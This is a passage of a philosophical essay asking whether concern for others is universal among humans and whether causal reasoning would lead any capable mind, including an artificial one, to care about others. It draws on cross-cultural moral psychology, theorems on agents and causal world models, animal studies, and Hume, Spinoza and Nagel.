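Barrett and colleagues questioned 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small-scale societies, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Himba herders in Namibia, the Shuar of Ecuador and villagers on Yasawa in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine. Each participant heard four stories, one each about striking a person, poisoning a village well, taking someone else's bag and breaking a food taboo. In some versions the character acted on purpose, and in others by accident, such as by mistaking the bag for his own. The rest left his intention unstated but gave him a motive for or against the act. Participants then rated how bad the act was, how much punishment the character deserved and what others would think of him.

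Averaged over all ten societies, the odds of a judgement one point harsher on a five-point scale were about five times as high when the character acted on purpose or had a motive. They were 20 times as high for theft and 7 times as high for poisoning. For the food taboo they were only 1.5 times as high, which could have been due to chance.

The effect of intention varied widely around these averages. It was greatest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, the two Western communities, and was not significant overall among the Himba or on Yasawa. Intention made little or no difference to how Hadza, Himba and Yasawan participants judged theft and poisoning. Societies differed most over theft and least over breaking a food taboo. One might have expected them to differ most over the food taboo, because earlier research in Western countries had suggested that intentions matter least for such offences.

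The team also asked what would excuse a man for hitting someone. Virtually everywhere, including Yasawa, people judged him much less harshly if he was defending himself or had to get past someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. People in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, but not Yasawans, were also lenient if he was insane or had stepped in to stop what he wrongly thought was a fight. No society excused him because he sincerely believed that hitting weak people was good for them.

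Barrett's team takes this to support a weak hypothesis, that people in every society consider reasons for action in some of their moral judgements, and to count against a strong one, that they do so in most judgements and in much the same way. The evidence from Yasawa is weaker than it looks, however, because a listener can excuse self-defence on the ground that the man was under attack, without thinking about his state of mind. Better evidence that Yasawans think about other people's minds comes from an earlier study in which Barrett and others tested whether young children expect people to act on false beliefs. Children on Yasawa and in communities in Ecuador and China responded much as Western children had, though later attempts to replicate tasks of this kind in Western countries have had mixed results. Yasawans may say little about intentions because, in parts of the Pacific, people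 consider it improper to speculate about why others act as they do.

Westerners sometimes disregard intentions too. A driver in Los Angeles can get a speeding ticket without meaning to speed, and *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* notes that people everywhere judge by actions and outcomes alone in some contexts. The same child may also rely on intentions more for one judgement than for another. In *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments*, three- and four-year-olds who watched puppet shows based their views about niceness and punishment on what the puppets had meant to do, but did so less consistently when choosing which puppet they liked.

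A blog post, *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, argues that the cross-cultural study has serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses. One limitation is its small samples. Each society had about 32 participants on average, divided among four versions of each story, so only about eight people in a typical society would have heard of a deliberate theft. Even when the researchers grouped deliberate acts with motivated ones, and accidents with acts the character had a motive to avoid, they were comparing about 16 people with 16 others. Groups of that size are large enough to detect an effect as large as the one in Los Angeles, but the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

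### Fairness in economic games

In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, in which case neither gets anything. If people cared only about money, they would give nothing in the first game and offer the smallest possible sum in the second. Around the turn of the century, Joseph Henrich and a team of field researchers took the ultimatum game to 15 small-scale societies and found none in which people behaved as if they cared only about money. But average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019) gives figures from a later series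 of dictator games, in which Americans gave away 45 per cent on average, the Shuar 34 per cent and the Hadza 26 per cent.

Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, suggest that such differences may come from how people interpret the game. Money from a visiting scientist could look like a windfall, a wage or a loan, and what is fair depends on which it is. Henrich's team found cases that fit this suggestion. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players refused offers of more than half the money. This makes sense if they saw the offer as a gift, because a large gift there puts the recipient in debt. The Orma of Kenya recognised a game about contributing to a common pot as harambee, their practice of collecting money for a school or a road.

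People in a single country also divide money differently depending on whose money it is. In *Universalism Across Private and Collective Allocation Channels*, Athias and Ventelou asked 1,017 people in France to split an imaginary 40 euros between a French person and a stranger living in France. On average, participants favoured the French person, and they gave the stranger up to 10 per cent less when the money belonged to the state than when it was their own. Those who wanted the state to treat the two more equally also contributed less of their own money to a common fund in a separate game.

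If Baumard and Sperber are right, people in different societies might have a similar sense of fairness and apply it to what they see as different situations. But nobody has stated a common principle precisely enough to predict what people in a society not yet studied will offer. The games do support the more modest claim that, in every population studied, some people give up something for a person who cannot make them.

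*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies judged a wrong less severely if it happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority approved of it. This is closer to the agent-relative pattern, in which people have reason to care about what is near to them, than to a concern for anyone who suffers anywhere. If all humans have moral concern, the tendency to focus it on what is near may also be universal.

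### Following norms

House and colleagues gave a simplified dictator game to 255 adults and 833 children aged 4 to 17 in eight societies. Participants could keep two rewards, or keep one and give one to an absent stranger. More than half the adults in Phoenix shared, compared with a fifth of the Shuar and the Hadza. In seven of the societies, adults also watched two videos and said which was more correct. In one, a local person said that sharing was right, and in the other, a local person said that keeping both rewards was right. Adults who preferred the generous video were more likely to have shared. So were adults who lived among people who preferred it, even after the researchers controlled for the participants' own opinions.

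In six of the societies, 720 children watched a generous, selfish or neutral video before they chose. Compared with the neutral video, the generous one roughly quadrupled the odds that a child would share, and the selfish one cut them by almost two-thirds. A model in which this responsiveness develops the same way everywhere fitted the data better than one in which each society has its own pattern. Children in Berlin and Phoenix reliably responded to the generous video by age four, and children in La Plata and Pune, and among the Shuar and the Wichí of Argentina, did so starting between about six and eight years old. From about age eight or ten, children's choices increasingly resembled those of the adults around them.

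The study's title calls this norm psychology universal, which is a strong conclusion to draw from six societies, four of them cities. For practical reasons, the researchers could not show the generous and selfish videos to children among the Hadza or on Tanna, an island in Vanuatu. They also acknowledge that the youngest children in Berlin and Phoenix may have been doing what they thought an adult wanted. Even so, it would be surprising to find a society where norms had no influence on children, because a society's norms would soon disappear if its children did not learn them.

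The link between norm-following and altruism is less clear. The children who heard that keeping everything was right shared less, so norm-following can increase or reduce generosity depending on what people around the child approve of. Helping also does not seem to begin with norm-following, since infants hand back dropped objects at about 14 months, years before children in these experiments reliably gave something up to comply with a norm.

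### Individuals who lack these attributes

Some people with psychopathy understand that they are hurting someone but feel little or no guilt. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (O'Connor, 2019) cites research showing that sociopaths reason and learn well but fail to behave morally in the normal way because of emotional deficits. It argues from this that morality is not just a by-product of human rationality, because if it were, people who reason well should also have normal moral feelings.

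Psychopathy is an imperfect example of reason without concern. It comes in degrees, and many people who have it are also reckless with their own futures, so their reasoning about what to do may not be entirely sound. Some may also have a capacity for empathy that they seldom use. In 2013 Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of offenders with psychopathy while they watched films of one hand caressing or hurting another. The offenders showed less activity than other men in brain regions that are active when people have such experiences themselves. The difference shrank considerably when the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling, though a brain response is not the same as concern.

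Newborn babies can't follow norms, reason about intentions or divide money fairly. Most will learn to, but having the potential to develop an ability is different from having it now. Some people with severe cognitive disabilities never acquire these abilities. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay has written about her daughter Sesha, who cannot speak or look after herself, but who loves music and is deeply affectionate with people she knows. Sesha may not be able to weigh reasons or apply a rule of fairness, but she has a warmth towards others that some people who reason very well lack.

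Such cases don't refute statements like "humans follow norms" or "humans care about one another". "Humans have ten fingers" is true although some people have nine. These statements describe what is typical of a species, so we can't conclude for certain from "humans have the attribute" that a particular person has it, or that she has reason to care because she has it.

### Whether a norm can bind those who fail to meet it

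If altruism is a norm, the existence of people who don't care about others doesn't refute it, just as the existence of bad reasoners doesn't refute logic. Someone who has never learned the rules of chess can still make an illegal move, and someone prone to a fallacy is still wrong to commit it. Philippa Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001) bases such a norm on the life of a species. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats what the others kill but doesn't join the hunt is defective. Humans likewise depend on one another's help and good faith, and on Foot's view a person who is indifferent to others is defective in a similar way.

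This does show that one cannot refute a norm by pointing out that people ignore it. But a norm needs some source of authority, and on this reply the source cannot be that everyone has the attribute, because not everyone does. It also matters why someone falls short. It makes no sense to tell a newborn that she ought to be more considerate, since she couldn't understand or comply. Philosophers disagree about whether the same is true of a person with severe psychopathy.

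Foot's version has a further problem for anyone who wants the norm to cover all minds. She judges a living thing by how its species lives, so a wolf that hunts alone is defective but a tiger that hunts alone is not. The non-human reasoner in the station does not belong to a species whose members depend on one another for help, so by Foot's standard there may be nothing wrong with it when it leaves the man on his bench. Her argument can explain why an indifferent human falls short, but it relies on a mutual dependence that other minds might not share.

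### What is panhuman, and in what form

Of the attributes tested across cultures, causal reasoning has the strongest evidence of being universal among humans. Populations disagree about what causes what, but no one has found a population whose members don't reason about causes. The capacity to read intentions is probably universal too, but people differ so much in when they use it that one couldn't predict how a Himba herder would judge a theft from how a Californian would. A readiness to learn and follow norms is plausibly universal, though the evidence from foragers is limited. On present evidence, no particular standard of fairness is universal, although some willingness to share may be.

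None of these is present in every human. The capacity to suffer comes closer, since newborns have it and so do people with the most severe cognitive disabilities, unless they are permanently unconscious. Dependence on others may have no exceptions, because every human who survived infancy had someone to look after them. But these two attributes make a person need help, and a baby has both long before she can help anyone.

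## Causal reasoning as a ground for concern

Causal reasoning appears in every human population studied, and of the proposed attributes it is probably the easiest to imagine in a non-human mind. A mind that chooses means to its ends needs some idea of what its actions will cause, because luck and habit will often fail it when its surroundings keep changing. So causal reasoning has a fair chance of being common to all capable minds, which can't be said of empathy. It is much less clear whether causal reasoning leads to concern for anyone, since the non-human reasoner in the station can work out exactly what would relieve the man's pain and still does nothing.

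### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

When air pressure drops, a barometer's needle falls and a storm often follows, so someone who sees the needle fall can expect a storm. If she pushes the needle down herself, she has no reason to expect one, because she hasn't changed the pressure. As *The effect of temporal information among events on Bayesian causal inference* points out, a creature that had learned only that low readings go with storms could not tell these cases apart. It might try to prevent a storm by holding the needle up.

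The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three kinds of question about such a system. "How likely is a storm, given that the needle has fallen?" is about observing, and a good record of past readings is enough to answer it. "How likely is a storm if I push the needle down?" is about intervening, and answering it requires a view about what causes what. The third and hardest kind is about what would have happened. If the needle fell last night and a storm came, would the storm still have come if somebody had jammed the needle at "fair"? To answer, one has to infer from the storm that the pressure was low, imagine the needle stuck while everything else stays the same, and conclude that the storm would have come anyway. People reason like this whenever they wonder whether they could have prevented an accident.

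### What a robust agent must have learned

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who studied control systems, published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They proved only that some best regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, which is a weaker claim than the title. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a more exact result, which concerns causes, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

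They consider an agent that makes a single decision. Its utility, or how well it does by its own standard, depends on the decision and on facts about its environment. They represent the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, together with the probability of each effect given its causes. Somebody then changes the environment, for instance by fixing a variable at one value, shifting it by a set amount, or choosing at random between such changes. The agent learns what the change was and has to decide well straight away, without practice. Its regret, δ, is how far it falls short:

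*δ = expected utility of the best policy − expected utility of the agent's policy*

A policy is a rule that chooses a decision based on what the agent can observe. The agent satisfies a regret bound if δ stays below a certain value after each of these changes.

Suppose an agent's regret is always zero. Richens and Everitt prove that anyone who knew its utility function, and its policy for every change, could reconstruct the causal diagram and all the probabilities for everything that directly or indirectly affects its utility. This includes causes that the agent never observes. If its regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction has errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies. They conclude that any agent this adaptable must have learned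 a causal model, however its designers built or trained it.

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's best decision switches. Suppose an agent loses 3 points for carrying an umbrella and 10 for getting wet, so it should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 0.3. An experimenter who doesn't know the usual chance of rain, *p*, tells the agent that she will make it rain with probability *q* and otherwise leave the weather alone. The chance of rain is now *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. She raises *q* from zero and finds that the agent starts taking the umbrella when *q* passes 0.125. At that point 0.125 + 0.875*p* must equal 0.3, so she has learned just from the agent's choices that *p* is 0.2. Richens and Everitt repeat this kind of step for the causes of rain, then for the causes of those causes, until they have recovered the whole diagram.

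Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a certain treatment. She has to sort them by risk, but she can't learn how by making random decisions and seeing what happens. To sort them well, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. An AI system that matched her would need to know much the same things.

### Limits of the theorem

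The theorem requires that the agent's decision does not alter the environment. Sorting patients by risk meets this condition, because the list a patient is put on does not change their health. Treating patients does not meet it, because treatment can change their health. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do affect their environment, such as a robot moving and transforming products in a factory. Richens and Everitt also assume that the best decision depends on the state of the environment, since otherwise an agent could always make the best decision while knowing nothing about it. They must also exclude some finely balanced environments, in which a cause happens never to affect which decision is best.

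The most demanding condition is that the agent copes with changes to any variable in its environment, which no human or animal does. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned part of the causal diagram, but they do not prove how much.

A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that the agent in the theorem is told that something has changed, while real agents have to find out through their senses. Richens and Everitt reasonably reply that being told makes the task easier, so any knowledge an agent needs even with that help is also needed without it. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) addresses the problem directly by asking what an agent must remember if it sees only its own history.

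The post's other objection is harder to answer. In the umbrella example, the experimenter did the reconstructing, and the agent may never have represented the chance of rain. Economists can likewise work out a utility function from the bets of anyone who bets consistently, but this doesn't show that the person consults a utility function in her head. The theorem shows that a robust agent's behaviour contains the information in a causal model, but not that the agent reasons with one.

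### Agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what an agent must know if its environment stays the same but its goals vary. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of up to *n* steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. δ is now a failure rate rather than a loss of utility.

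The researchers show how to recover from such an agent's choices the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. They offer it a choice between two goals, for example that the action should have this result at most 30 times in the next 100 attempts, or that it should do so more than 30 times. The goal it goes for is evidence of which is likelier. By varying the number they can close in on *P*, and the error is at most

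*√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )*

This comes to about 0.10 for a result that follows half the time and an agent that manages 51-step goals with δ at 0.04, and to about 0.01 at 5,001 steps. So an agent that succeeds at long tasks must have learned its environment in fine detail, even if it fails quite often. In a small simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method worked well on average even for agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment, and to agents competent at far fewer goals.

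Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action does not need such a model. The model that long-range agents need is less fully causal than the one in the 2024 theorem. It gives the likely result of each action, but it may not show which of two things that change together causes the other. An agent needs this causal information if somebody changes the environment, but not if only its goals change.

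Capable minds that pursue varied goals in changing environments therefore very probably have something like causal knowledge, though a mind with one fixed routine may not need any.

### Rats, dogs and baboons

Animals are the only non-human minds whose causal reasoning researchers have tested for decades, and the results are disputed. *Inferring Unseen Causes* notes that an animal can often exploit a causal pattern just by learning that one thing follows another, so experimenters look for cases in which association and causal reasoning predict different behavior.

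Blaisdell and colleagues tested causal reasoning in rats. They trained rats to learn that a light came before a tone and, on other occasions, before food. A rat that took the light to be the cause of both should expect food when it hears the tone, since the tone suggests that the light has been on. Some rats were then able to sound the tone by pressing a lever, while others heard it at the same times whatever they did. The rats that sounded the tone themselves checked for food less often. A causal reasoner should do the same, because a tone it produced itself is not evidence that the light has been on.

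Dwyer and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, that a rat busy with a lever has less time to put its nose in the food trough. In *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, Bowers and Timberlake (2018) repeated the experiment with 20 rats and recorded their movements continuously. They found the main effect again, along with behaviour that fitted neither explanation. They think a hungry rat treats the lever as part of feeding and will seize it much as it would seize a live cricket. On this account, the rats that pressed the lever were at a peak of feeding motivation when the tone began, so they behaved differently from rats that heard it while doing something else. If they are right, the rats acted as a causal model predicts without reasoning from one, which is the possibility the Alignment Forum post raises about artificial agents.

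Dogs did worse in a study by Bastos, Foster and colleagues (2026), *Do dogs rationally infer the causes of failed actions?* Pet dogs watched two people try to open two gates. In one experiment, one person opened both gates and the other opened neither, so the person seemed to be at fault. In the other, both people opened the same gate and failed to open the one next to it, so the gate seemed to be at fault. The dog's owner then called it from behind the fence while one person stood at each gate. A dog that understood the failures should have gone to the competent person in the first experiment and to the working gate in the second. The 20 dogs in each experiment showed no sign of doing so. Human infants make a similar distinction when a toy won't work. They tend to reach for a new toy if it has failed for several people, but are more likely to hand it to a parent if it has worked for some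 people and not others. Something about the procedure may still explain the dogs' failure.

Guinea baboons may not see one shape launching another as causal in the way human adults do, but *A comparative study of causal perception in Guinea baboons* does not conclude that they have no grasp of causes. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) argues more generally that many organisms thrive with little ability to reason from an internal model of the world. Humans need such a model because they solve many different problems.

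None of these animals comes close to meeting the theorems' conditions, so their failures don't count against the theorems. But the failures do make it doubtful that all minds reason causally, even if all versatile minds do. It also seems that a mind can have some warmth towards others with little causal reasoning. Dogs, for example, are good at recognising human emotions, and few people who live with a dog doubt that it is attached to them.

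### Hume on how an inference becomes a feeling

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume gives causal inference a large role in concern for others. He thinks that we don't perceive other people's feelings directly, but infer them from their effects, such as tears or a groan, or from their causes. For example, he says that watching assistants lay out bandages and heat irons for surgery would fill him with pity and terror even before the operation began.

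So far the observer has only an idea of the patient's fear. For Hume, an idea is a fainter copy of an impression, and the idea of fear differs from actual fear mainly in force and liveliness. An idea can therefore turn into the feeling itself if something makes it lively enough. Hume thinks that we are always vividly aware of ourselves, and that some of this vividness passes to our ideas of people related to us by resemblance, nearness, or family. This makes the observer's idea of the patient's fear livelier, until the observer is afraid too. Hume calls this process sympathy. Although it begins with an inference, it is closer to what psychologists call emotional contagion than to pity.

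Only the first stage, inferring the patient's fear, is causal reasoning. A mind could make that inference and have an idea of the fear without feeling it. Whether the idea becomes a feeling depends on how vividness spreads in that mind, and Hume presents this as a fact about human nature. His account relies heavily on how closely human beings resemble one another in body and mind, so a mind that resembled humans less would presumably feel less of what they feel. If it had never felt fear, then on Hume's principles it could not form a proper idea of fear, because he thinks every simple idea copies an earlier impression. It could think of the patient's state only as whatever makes people tremble and go pale.

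Hume needs a further link between feeling for someone and wishing them well to explain how shared fear leads to a wish to relieve it. He admits that this link is contingent, and says that nature could, without contradiction, have joined love to a desire for the loved person's misery. He also describes a principle called comparison, which works in the opposite direction from sympathy. Someone safe on shore who sees a ship in trouble may make the same inference about the sailors as a sympathetic observer would, and enjoy her own safety more because of it.

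One might object that Hume's view of understanding another person is too thin. Roessler and Perner (2015), in *Pro-social cognition*, argue that young children understand actions by seeing what there is good reason to do. On this view, a toddler makes sense of Max's taking an umbrella by grasping that getting wet is unpleasant and that an umbrella prevents it. She need not think about Max's beliefs and desires. If getting wet would be bad, anyone who can help has a reason to do so, and she therefore has a reason to warn Max that it is raining. If this is right, a toddler who understands Max's action also has a reason to help him.

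This is a plausible account of why small children help so readily. But according to Roessler and Perner, people step from "good for Max" to "good" because they value one another, and being ready to make that step is part of valuing someone. A mind that didn't value Max could still know that rain is unpleasant for him and that umbrellas keep it off. It could even use his desires and beliefs to predict that he will take an umbrella, as a chess player can predict a move she hopes her opponent won't make.

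### Spinoza on wanting for others what one wants for oneself

Hume relies on a feature of human feeling to get from understanding to concern. In his *Ethics* (1677), Baruch Spinoza tries to make the same step without relying on such a feature. He thinks that to understand anything is to understand it through its causes, and that people live by reason to the extent that they act from this kind of understanding. In a note to proposition 18 of Part IV, he says that people who live by reason want nothing for themselves that they do not also want for others. He argues for this in proposition 37 and the propositions leading up to it, roughly as follows.

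1. Everything strives to keep itself in being, and reason asks each person to seek what is really to their own advantage.
2. For someone who lives by reason, the greatest advantage is understanding.
3. Nothing is more useful to a human being than other human beings who live by reason, because they agree with her in nature.
4. She therefore wants others to live by reason, which means that she wants them to have understanding too.
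5. Understanding is not scarce. Everyone can enjoy it together, so she loses nothing when others gain it.

If this works, a mind can start from self-interest and come to want for everyone else the same good it seeks for itself. The last step is attractive because much conflict between people comes from wanting things that only one of them can have, while one person can have knowledge without depriving anyone else of it.

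Most of the difficulty lies in the third step. As it stands, it makes the good of others desirable because cooperating with them is useful. That is an instrumental desire, like wanting to go to Main Street for an espresso, and it would not obviously give anyone a reason to help the man on the bench if he was never going to be of use. Some readers think this objection misses the force of Spinoza's view. He says in the same note that when two individuals of the same nature join together, they form a single individual twice as powerful. If other people are in some sense part of a larger self, their good is not just a means to mine. But a mind would have to accept a good deal of Spinoza's metaphysics to find this persuasive, and being able to reason about causes does not commit it to that.

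The third step also depends on a shared nature. In a note to proposition 37, Spinoza grants that animals have feelings but holds that humans may use them as they please, because animals do not agree with us in nature and their emotions are different from ours. He attributes objections to killing them to superstition and soft-heartedness. So the argument excludes some beings who can certainly suffer. Whether it covers the non-human reasoner depends on which similarity matters. If sharing in reason is enough, the reasoner and the man on the bench may owe each other concern, while a dog or a newborn baby is owed none for its own sake. If the agreement has to include having a human body and human emotions, the argument gives the reasoner no more reason to care about people than it gives people to care about animals.

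Spinoza did not think a reasonable person should help out of pity, which he considered painful and, for such a person, useless. But he added that someone moved to help neither by reason nor by pity is rightly called inhuman. He meant the word as a criticism, but it would simply describe the reasoner in the station.

### One treatment and several agents

A simple calculation separates what causal knowledge contributes from what concern contributes. Suppose a treatment raises a patient's chance of recovery from 0.2 to 0.9, recovery is worth 10 to the patient, and giving the treatment lowers the agent's own welfare by 2. The patient's expected gain is 0.7 × 10, or 7. If the agent gives the patient's good a weight of *a* relative to its own, treating is worth 7*a* − 2 to the agent. It will therefore treat the patient only if *a* is above 2/7, or about 0.29.

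| Weight on the patient's good (*a*) | Value of treating (7*a* − 2) | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Treats |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | Treats |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | Does not treat, but would if it cost less than 1.4 |
| 0 | −2 | Does not treat, and would not bother even at a tiny cost |
| −1 | −9 | Does not treat, and would pay up to 7 to stop someone else from treating |

Every agent in the table has the same causal model, so they all know that the treatment works and how well. The agent with *a* = 0 has made no mistake about medicine, and more medical knowledge would not change its decision. The agent with *a* = −1 wants the patient to stay ill, and it can use its knowledge of what would cure him to prevent his recovery.

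Causal knowledge still makes a great difference to what a caring agent does. If the agent wrongly believed that the treatment raised the chance of recovery only from 0.2 to 0.3, it would expect the patient to gain 1 and would treat him only if *a* were above 2. Even an agent that cared about the patient one and a half times as much as about itself would refuse. If it thought that withholding the treatment would save him, its concern would lead it to withhold the treatment. So an agent needs causal understanding to help people reliably, but that understanding is not sufficient for wanting to help them. It isn't necessary for wanting to help either, since a toddler can want her mother to feel better without having any idea what would achieve it.

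Richens and Everitt's theorem, which shows that an agent needs an accurate model of whatever affects its own utility, is consistent with this. The patient's recovery doesn't affect the utility of the agent with *a* at zero. That agent's best decision is to withhold the treatment whether it cures, kills or does nothing, and the theorem doesn't cover agents whose best decision never varies. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that a capable mind will understand what is good for beings it doesn't care about, unless their condition affects something else it wants. For example, a hospital manager who doesn't care about patients may still need to predict when they will leave their beds. An agent that wants people to recover has to learn what makes them recover, but the proof doesn't show that learning this would lead an agent to care about their recovery.

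Richens and Everitt also point out that a causal model can serve any objective over the same variables. They treat this as good news about general ability, because an agent that has learned one task can use its model for others, but it is equally true of the agent at −1.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) reaches a related result by a different method. It considers an environment with *n* states and *m* possible actions, in which an agent's reward depends on which states it passes through. Someone who knows nothing about the environment and then learns which policy is best gains *n* log *m* bits of information about it. With 8 states and 4 actions, that is 16 bits. This holds for every pattern of rewards except one that rewards all states equally. An agent rewarded when patients recover and an agent rewarded when they relapse will act differently,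 but their policies carry the same amount of information about the hospital.

Psychologists have found something similar in people. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) distinguishes the breadth of moral thinking, which is how many beings and interests someone takes into account, from its depth, which is how far she works out the consequences. One person might think through every effect of a decision on her son but consider nobody else, while another might consider thousands of people and simply give them all equal shares. Research the paper cites suggests that people whose moral thinking is broad do not necessarily reason in more depth, or the reverse. Breadth and depth draw on the same limited time and attention, so a better reasoner who already cared about others could take more of them into account.

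### Whether a mind that understood itself would stop favouring itself

The best reply is that the uncaring agent in the table has left itself out of its causal model. It gives full weight to its own loss of 2 and no weight to the patient's gain of 7. If it understood causes completely, it would also understand why it does this. In a human, the explanation would involve natural selection, which favoured animals that looked after themselves and their young. In an artificial mind, it might involve training. Neither explanation would include the claim that this mind's good is more important than anyone else's. Spinoza complained that people think of humanity as a kingdom within the kingdom of nature, exempt from its laws. A mind that instead saw itself as one product of causes among many might find it hard to go on treating itself as special.

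This argument has some force, since people who believe that they deserve more than others sometimes lose confidence in that belief when they learn how much of their success was luck. But the uncaring agent need not believe that its good is more important. It may only want its own good and not the patient's, and learning where a want came from doesn't usually remove it. For example, most people who learn that their taste for sugar evolved when sugar was scarce still want sweet food.

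The argument also applies to sympathy. Natural selection explains a mother's love for her child at least as well as it explains her concern for herself. If a causal explanation discredits a motive, it discredits both, and a mind that applied the argument consistently would end up with fewer concerns of every kind.

Suppose, though, that the agent does give up its special standing. Write *s* for the weight it puts on its own costs, so that it helps when 7*a* is more than 2*s*. The uncaring agent has *s* at 1 and *a* at 0. To stop favouring itself, it must make the two weights equal. It could raise *a* to 1, in which case it would treat the patient, or lower *s* to 0, in which case it would have no reason either to treat him or not to. Causal understanding doesn't favour one of these over the other. Some minds already give themselves no special standing and still wouldn't treat the patient.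 For example, a mind that cares only about proving theorems objects to the 2 because it could have spent the time on a proof, and it would object just as much if another mind were going to write the proof.

The reply succeeds only if the mind already thinks its own good is worth wanting because it is good, and not just because it is its own. If such a mind found nothing that distinguished its good from the patient's, it would have good reason to want both. Whether a mind that plans for its own future must think of its good this way is a question about self-concern, which causal knowledge does not answer.

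## Arguments from concern for one's own future

A dentist tells a man that one of his teeth will hurt badly next winter unless he has it filled this week. The man feels no pain now and does not care about the pain he would feel next winter. Most people would say that he still has a reason to prevent that pain by having the tooth filled. Some philosophers have argued that anyone who accepts this has already accepted much of the case for having reasons to prevent other people's pain. Their arguments rely on a capacity that even very selfish people usually have, which is to see themselves as lasting through time and as one being among others.

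### Nagel's argument from prudence to altruism

In *The Possibility of Altruism*, Thomas Nagel compares distance in time with the separation between people. His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Prudence needs no present desire. The man has a reason now to prevent next winter's pain, whether or not he now wants to prevent it.
2. He has this reason because the present is only one time among others, all equally real. Someone who recognised only reasons that refer to "now" could agree that he will have a reason to want relief in winter, yet find nothing in this to act on today.
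3. The man can also see himself as one person among others who are equally real. From this impersonal standpoint, he describes the world without saying which of the people in it he is.
4. Whatever he believes about himself in the first person, he should be able to believe about the same person from the impersonal standpoint. He thinks of the facts differently, but they are the same facts.
5. To judge that he has a reason is partly to accept a justification for doing or wanting something. Nagel calls this the judgement's motivational content.
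6. If he recognises only reasons that refer to "me", his impersonal judgement about himself lacks this content until he adds "and that person is me". So he cannot make the same judgement about himself impersonally. Nagel considers this a practical form of solipsism, the belief that one's own mind is the only real one.
7. To avoid it, the man has to recognise agent-neutral reasons. If his pain gives him a reason to want relief, it gives everyone a reason to want him to have it, and other people's pain gives him reasons too.

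A follower of Hume would reject the first step, because on that view the man has a reason to have the tooth filled only if doing so would serve one of his desires. Nagel replies by distinguishing two kinds of desire. Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, describes an unmotivated desire as one that is simply caused in us, and a motivated desire as one we can give reasons for. If the man goes to the dentist, he presumably wants to avoid the pain, but he may want this because he sees that he has a reason to avoid it.

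In *A Niggle at Nagel*, Charles Pigden thinks that Nagel's brief passage on motivated desires contains a bad argument that has had undeserved influence. Nagel's point does leave a gap, because the reason behind a desire may depend on another desire. A shopper, for example, may want to buy groceries because she is hungry. Still, few people think the man's indifference cancels his reason to look after his tooth, and Nagel's argument needs no stronger claim about prudence.

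### Someone standing on your foot

The later steps are easier to follow with one of Nagel's own examples, which Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* discusses. Suppose that Nagel has gout and a stranger in a grey coat is standing on his toes. Nagel judges that he has a reason to want the stranger to move. This could follow from either of two principles:

*For any person p, if someone is standing on p's foot, p has reason to want it to stop.*

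*For any person p, if someone is standing on p's foot, everyone has reason to want it to stop.*

Nagel then describes the scene impersonally. Someone is standing on the foot of a person called T. N., and it hurts. By the first principle, T. N. has a reason to want the other person to move. Nagel can agree with this without wanting anything himself, just as he might agree that a chess player has a reason to move her bishop. He starts to want something only when he remembers that he is T. N. By the second principle, everyone has a reason to want the foot free. Nagel can accept this reason before he knows whose foot it is, and the reason also applies to the person standing on it.

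The second principle also fits how people react. Korsgaard notes that Nagel asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" A man whose sore foot a stranger is treading on would resent it as well as dislike it, and resentment includes the thought that the stranger has a reason to stop. The stranger knows him only as some person or other, so the man must think that any person's pain gives others a reason. This commits him to the same view when he treads on someone else's foot.

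This is a good argument against someone who resents others but thinks he owes them nothing, though it has less force against a mind that doesn't resent anything. The non-human reasoner in the station might treat a person standing on its foot like a fallen branch, as something to remove. It would not think the stranger had wronged it or overlooked a reason, so it would make no claim on others that it could extend to them.

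### Sturgeon's criticism

The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon replied to Nagel in 1974. According to William Thomas's *The Solipsism of Self-Interest* (2026), Sturgeon's most damaging point is about how impersonal judgements could motivate anyone.

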